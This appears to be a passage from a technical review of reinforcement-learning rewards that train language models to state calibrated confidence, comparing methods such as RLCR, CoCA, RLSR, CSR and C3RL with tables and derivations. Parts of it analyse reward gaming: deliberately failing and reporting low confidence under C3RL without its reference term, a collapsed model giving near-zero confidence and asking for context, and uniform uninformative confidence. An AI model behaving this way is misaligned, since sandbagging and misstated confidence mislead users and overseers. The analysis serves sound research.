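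A reward could also add two separate absolute errors, one against m and one against z. With equal weights, the best number is m, so the model is calibrated for each question. But the best number is m even for an answer the model has good reason to doubt, so this reward gives the model no reason to rate answers to the same question differently. Squared error avoids both problems.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on DeepScaleR problems and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. DCPO lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.435 in the untrained model to 0.128. Its average accuracy was 4.3% higher than RLCR's and about the same as that of correctness-only training.

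The accuracy advantage held up in Fan and colleagues' comparison, but the advantage in confidence did not, because DCPO ranked answers slightly better than RLCR but had a worse Brier score. A distorting loss would produce confidence scores that rank answers well but are too high or too low, though other causes could too. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, DCPO ranked mathematics answers worse than RLCR did.

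### Stating the confidence before the answer

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, go all the way to λ = 1. In their method, CoCA, the model writes its confidence first and answers afterwards. The reward for the confidence s is

−(s − m)²

where m is again the group's success rate. The answer gets the ordinary correctness reward, and each reward applies only to its own part of the text.

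A model that states its confidence before answering has seen only the question. The number can't reflect an arithmetic slip the model makes later, so at best it estimates how often the model solves questions like this one. If the model answers the same question ten times, its right and wrong attempts get the same confidence, apart from random variation, and the AUROC among them is 0.5. The number therefore can't help choose between sampled answers. It does suit routing, which needs only differences between questions, and the system gets it before the model generates an answer.

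Li and colleagues divide each advantage by the group's standard deviation, the step that made Bereket and Leskovec's models overconfident. Using the group's success rate as the confidence target removes most of that overconfidence. With the division, confidence settles near the median of its target instead of the mean. If each answer has a 0.7 chance of being correct, the median is 1 for a single answer's label and 0.75 for the success rate of eight answers.

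They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only on mathematics and compared CoCA with RLCR and with majority voting, which uses agreement among several sampled answers as the confidence. The last column gives the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model writes on mathematics questions before the confidence is available.

| Method | Accuracy: maths, code, facts | AUROC: maths, code, facts | Tokens, maths |
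|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 54.4%, 79.3%, 32.9% | 0.80, 0.69, 0.75 | 9,549 |
| RLCR | 49.0%, 74.5%, 25.2% | 0.85, 0.67, 0.67 | 840 |
| CoCA | 49.9%, 77.5%, 29.0% | 0.73, 0.74, 0.70 | 10 |

On mathematics, CoCA's AUROC was 0.73 and RLCR's was 0.85, a substantial gap, although Li and colleagues describe the differences in AUROC as small. One would expect RLCR to do better there, because its confidence comes after the reasoning and CoCA's comes before it. CoCA is slightly ahead on code and factual questions. Its ECE in this run was 0.12 on mathematics, 0.15 on code and 0.22 on factual questions.

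The gap on mathematics didn't reappear when Wang and colleagues compared the two methods using Qwen3-8B, where the AUROCs were almost the same. Li and colleagues themselves warn that AUROC on small, hard mathematics sets can shift with random variation in training. Their figures for CoCA on mathematics showed no steady trend as model size increased, at 0.82, 0.88 and 0.71 for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

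In their ablation, replacing the separate rewards with a single combined reward for the whole response lowered the AUROC on code from 0.74 to 0.52. The AUROC stayed about the same on mathematics (0.74) and factual questions (0.69).

In another experiment, Li and colleagues reproduced a collapse like the one Damani and colleagues saw by training a model first for correctness, then only on the confidence reward. Its responses became much shorter, and it answered a simple vector problem by stating a confidence of 0.003 and asking for more context. The target m depends on the model's own answers, so a model that always fails can easily predict m.

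### Rewarding the order of a whole batch

A user who keeps only the most trustworthy answers needs them ranked correctly but doesn't need accurate percentages. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called RLSR, which bases its reward on the area under the risk-coverage curve.

A wrong answer near the top of the ranking adds the most to this area, because it stays in the selection at almost every coverage. For N answers ranked from least confident (r = 1) to most confident (r = N), the weight of an error is

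α = 1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1)

and the area is the sum of the weights of the wrong answers, divided by N. With four answers the weights are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08.

Luo and colleagues describe two difficulties in using this as a reward. It penalises errors but gives no reward for right answers, so a confident right answer and a lucky guess get the same reward. The weights also depend on an answer's rank in the whole dataset, while training uses only a small batch at a time.

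To address the missing signal, they reward a right answer with +α and a wrong one with −α. The weights always average 1, so the new objective equals twice the original area minus 1, and the same ordering is best for both. For the ranking, they pool 32 answers to each of 48 questions and rank all 1,536 together. GRPO then compares the answers to each question as usual.

This reward removes the shortcut that makes RLCR's gains misleading. If a model gives every answer the same confidence, all the weights equal 1 and the reward is +1 or −1 whatever that confidence is, so lowering it from 0.95 to 0.60 doesn't change the reward.

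But the reward has a flaw of its own. Suppose answers i and j are neighbours in the ranking, and i moves above j. The weight of i rises by some amount d and the weight of j falls by d. The expected reward of the whole batch changes by

d(2p_i − 1) − d(2p_j − 1) = 2d(p_i − p_j)

This is positive when i is the more reliable answer, as it should be. But the update for answer i uses only i's own reward, which changes by d(2p_i − 1), and that is positive whenever p_i is above one half, even if j is far more reliable. Each answer therefore earns the most reward with the highest confidence if it is more likely right than wrong, and with the lowest otherwise. In the limit, the model would state only two confidence values. It also has little incentive to attempt hard questions, because an answer with the lowest confidence has a weight close to zero whether it is right or wrong.

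Luo and colleagues' trained model hadn't reached that limit. On questions like those in HotpotQA, 66.0% of the answers in its most confident tenth were right, compared with 57.2% in its most confident half, so within that half, higher confidence still went with higher accuracy.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each reward, once on HotpotQA and once on Big-Math. They report risk-coverage area and ECE (lower is better for both), but not AUROC.

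| Training set and test | Area, RLCR | Area, RLSR | ECE, RLCR | ECE, RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, similar questions | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Big-Math, mathematics | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Big-Math, five other datasets | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

RLSR has the smaller area and the worse ECE in every row. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on HotpotQA, for example, its area on similar questions was 0.41, compared with 0.43 for RLCR. RLSR's accuracy over all questions was similar to or slightly lower than that of the other methods.

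To see where the gain came from, Luo and colleagues looked at HotpotQA questions that the correctness-only, RLCR and RLSR models all got right or all got wrong. RLSR's average confidence was 0.89 on the right answers and 0.52 on the wrong ones, while RLCR's was 0.45 and 0.39. RLCR's confidence was nearly constant here despite a low ECE of 0.05, which makes it a clear case of uninformative confidence.

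It is also hard to reconcile with the original results. On the same 500 held-out HotpotQA questions, Damani and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.80 for RLCR. At their accuracy of 44%, that AUROC would typically mean that about two thirds of the most confident half of answers were right. In Luo and colleagues' version, 47.2% of that half were right. Luo and colleagues trained every method with a very small adapter, a limited set of added weights, which may not have been enough for RLCR. So part of RLSR's lead may come from a weak baseline.

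RLSR's lead also shrinks in other checks. With five seeds and some randomness in the answers, the areas on similar questions were 0.478 ± 0.006 for RLSR and 0.509 ± 0.012 for RLCR, a gap of 0.03 instead of 0.07. On four of the other datasets, which a language model graded, RLSR's lead was 0.04 with the original 8-billion-parameter judge, 0.02 with a 32-billion-parameter one and 0.01 with gpt-oss-20b. After training on Big-Math, RLCR did better than RLSR on MATH-500, 0.33 against 0.36.

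In a simulated medical deployment, the researchers looked for a confidence threshold that would give 75% accuracy on MedQA. Of the 1,273 test questions, the threshold for RLSR accepted only 38 (3.0%), of which the model got 30 right (78.9%). The threshold for RLCR accepted 18 (1.4%), of which the model got 13 right (72.2%). These samples are too small to rank the methods.

RLSR needs only a ranking, so it can also use other sources of confidence. When Luo and colleagues measured confidence by the agreement among eight answers, the correctness-only model had an area of 0.37 on similar questions, better than the 0.44 RLSR had when the model stated its confidence as a number. RLSR trained with agreement reached 0.35. A user who can sample eight answers per question therefore gains more from sampling than from changing the reward.

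Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ORCE*, also propose an order-aware way of aligning stated confidence. One general way to reward order is to compare pairs, which avoids RLSR's pull towards the extremes. Suppose answer i earns a point for being above j when i is right and j is wrong, and for being below j when i is wrong and j is right. Its expected gain from being above j is

p_i(1 − p_j) − (1 − p_i)p_j = p_i − p_j

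So ranking each answer in its proper place also maximises that answer's own reward. Pairing answers to the same question rewards the model for spotting failed attempts, while pairing answers to different questions mostly rewards it for recognising difficulty. A pairwise reward still needs a correctness term, because an answer that is sure to be wrong earns p_j on average when ranked below answer j, while an honest attempt earns only (1 − p_i)p_j.

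### Agreement between sampled answers

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, do not have the model state its confidence as a number. They found that a Llama model trained with RLCR gave different confidences to responses that contained the same answer. Their method, CSR, trains the model so that its sampled answers agree when they are right and disagree when they are wrong, and uses the amount of agreement as the confidence.

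For each answer, let g be the share of the other answers in the group that mean the same thing. The reward is

R = z + w · [z·g + (1 − z)(1 − g)]

The reward is higher for right answers that match other answers and for wrong answers that don't. The weight w grows during training. The correctness term z is necessary because the bracket alone can be maximised by eight different wrong answers.

Increasing the weight w is risky on hard questions. Suppose one of eight answers is right and the seven wrong ones all differ. The right answer has g = 0 and gets a reward of 1, while each wrong answer gets w. Yu and colleagues raise w from below the weight on correctness to above it. Once w exceeds 1, the update on such a question makes the right answer less likely.

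After training, the program samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, which measures how spread out the answers are. The confidence is exp(−entropy), which is 1 when all the answers agree and 1/8 when eight answers all differ. It can differ from the success rate. If five of eight answers agree and are right, and the other three all differ, the confidence is 0.34 but the success rate is 0.625. All attempts at a question also share the same confidence, so it can't separate one attempt from another.

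Yu and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested them on HotpotQA, TriviaQA, MS MARCO and NQ-Open. The figures are averages over the four datasets.

| Model and method | Confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, correctness only | agreement | 44.9% | 0.767 | 0.186 |
| Llama, RLCR | stated | 40.5% | 0.702 | 0.163 |
| Llama, CSR | agreement | 43.0% | 0.834 | 0.108 |
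| Qwen, correctness only | agreement | 33.8% | 0.782 | 0.258 |
| Qwen, RLCR | stated | 35.6% | 0.703 | 0.199 |
| Qwen, CSR | agreement | 32.9% | 0.868 | 0.111 |
| Mistral, correctness only | agreement | 44.3% | 0.748 | 0.206 |
| Mistral, RLCR | stated | 41.0% | 0.675 | 0.184 |
| Mistral, CSR | agreement | 44.3% | 0.805 | 0.130 |

CSR and RLCR differ in both the reward and the source of the confidence, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the reward. Agreement among answers from the untrained models already gave AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.79, higher than RLCR's stated confidence. Comparing CSR with correctness-only training does isolate the reward, since both use agreement. CSR's AUROC is 0.06 to 0.09 higher, with accuracy unchanged for Mistral and one to two points lower for the other two models. The gain is still substantial, and part of it carries over to datasets outside the training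 set.

### C3RL's reference accuracy

C3RL, from Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling with Confidence*, adds information that the program collects before training. The untrained model answers each question ten times, and the program tags the question as "all correct", "partially correct" or "all incorrect". The model then trains on the sum of three terms:

- 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
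- +β if the model is right with a confidence above 5 on a scale from 1 to 10, or wrong with a confidence of 5 or lower, and −β otherwise.
- +α for a right answer to an "all incorrect" question and −α for a wrong answer to an "all correct" one.

The confidence affects only the second term. If an answer has a chance p of being right, a high number earns β(2p − 1) on average and a low one earns β(1 − 2p). The model should therefore write a number above 5 when p is above one half, but whether it writes 6 or 10 makes no difference. A single user who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one faces the same decision. RLCR averages over users with every level of stakes, so it also rewards distinguishing a 0.6 chance of being right from a 0.9 chance.

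The reference term is meant to stop the model from failing on purpose and reporting low confidence. Without it, an honest attempt with a probability of success p below one half earns p + β(1 − 2p), while a deliberate failure earns β, which is more whenever β is above 0.5. The reference term penalises failures only on "all correct" questions, about 13% of the training set. It adds a reward for success on "all incorrect" questions, but has no effect on the "partially correct" ones, which make up 64% of the set.

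The table shows averages over a test set similar to the training data and two general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, AGIEval and MMLU. Each figure is the average of three test runs with different seeds.

| Model and method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, RLCR | 64.4% | 0.674 | 0.163 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, C3RL without the reference term | 64.7% | 0.677 | 0.142 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, C3RL | 64.5% | 0.696 | 0.107 |
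| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Brier term only | 56.6% | 0.761 | 0.117 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RLCR | 46.7% | 0.709 | 0.112 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, C3RL without the reference term | 49.3% | 0.679 | 0.147 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, C3RL | 50.1% | 0.691 | 0.159 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Brier term only | 23.3% | 0.667 | 0.081 |

Yang and colleagues' claim that C3RL beats RLCR in both performance and calibration holds for the Qwen model but not for Llama, where C3RL is more accurate and RLCR has the better AUROC and ECE. The reference term improves AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02 and worsens ECE on Llama.

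The correctness terms prevent a large drop in accuracy. When the Llama model was trained with the Brier term alone, its accuracy on the questions most like its training data fell from 37.2% to 13.1%, even though its ECE, 0.060, was the lowest of any method.

When Wang and colleagues compared five methods on Qwen3-8B, C3RL had the lowest AUROC on mathematics. A reward that distinguishes only two levels of confidence would explain a low AUROC, but differences in model and data from the original C3RL experiments could also matter.

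### Repairing the level afterwards

None of the order-based rewards guarantees calibration, because they give the same reward to confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 as to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. But relabelling can correct the level, as it did for model C, and it preserves the order as long as higher confidences stay higher. For example, relabelling can correct the confidences distorted by absolute error. For answers that the model can't tell apart, a stated confidence c above 0.5 corresponds to a success rate of 2c − 1, and one below 0.5 to 2c, so 0.85 becomes 0.7 and 0.15 becomes 0.3.

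As model A showed, relabelling can't restore a distinction that the stated number has lost. The rewards above differ in what they allow a model to lose in this way, even if it follows them perfectly:

| Reward | What the best confidence reflects | What relabelling can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | The answer's own chance of being right | Nothing is lost |
| Squared error against a mixed target | Part question, part answer | Some of the order between questions |
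| CoCA | The question's success rate | Differences between answers to one question |
| RLSR, with each answer's own reward | Whether the chance is above one half | Differences on either side of one half |
| C3RL | Whether the chance is above one half | Differences on either side of one half |
| CSR | Agreement on the question | Differences between answers to one question |

The mixed target can fail to rank answers by their chance of being correct, even when confidence doesn't obviously collapse. At λ = 0.5, an answer with a 0.5 chance of being correct on a question with a 0.9 success rate gets a confidence of 0.7, and so does an answer with a 0.9 chance on a question with a 0.5 success rate.

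By this table, RLCR should be the best choice, since its optimum loses nothing. The argument for the other rewards is that a model can get most of RLCR's gain by giving every answer the same confidence, and small models in short runs often stop near that point. A worse optimum may be worth accepting if training gets closer to it. A fair test would relabel the RLCR and RLSR models' confidences using the same held-out answers, then compare their Brier scores. The ECE figures above use the raw confidences, so they include an RLSR fault that is easy to fix.

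Relabelling has limits as well. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides the logarithm of the odds by a single fitted number T:

new c = sigmoid((1/T) · ln(c / (1 − c)))

Luo and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the correctness-only model on MedQA, dividing the log odds of each confidence score by a constant T and converting the result back into a probability with the sigmoid function. The best T was about 47.9, which compressed the confidence range from 0 to 1 into 0.38 to 0.62. The risk-coverage curve did not change, and no threshold reached the 75% target before or after scaling.

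Temperature scaling also never moves a confidence across 0.5. If a model states 0.9 on questions it gets right 12% of the time, temperature scaling can lower that confidence only to 0.5. A map with an added offset, or one that replaces each range of confidence with its success rate, can go lower. But the second kind can merge neighbouring ranges with similar success rates, which creates new ties.

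The probabilities of the numbers a model might have written can sometimes break ties that exist before relabelling, but only if they follow the order of the scale. *LoVeC* (2025) compared training methods on long answers. In its worked examples, a model trained with GRPO gave the highest probability to one number and steadily lower probabilities to numbers further away, while a model trained by supervised fine-tuning did not keep this order. The average over possible digits may therefore be more informative after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning alone.

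A relabelling also works only for questions like those used to fit it, so each new kind of question needs its own correctly graded sample. After Big-Math training, RLSR's ECE was 0.18 on mathematics and 0.34 on the other datasets, so a relabelling fitted on mathematics would leave much of the error on those datasets uncorrected.
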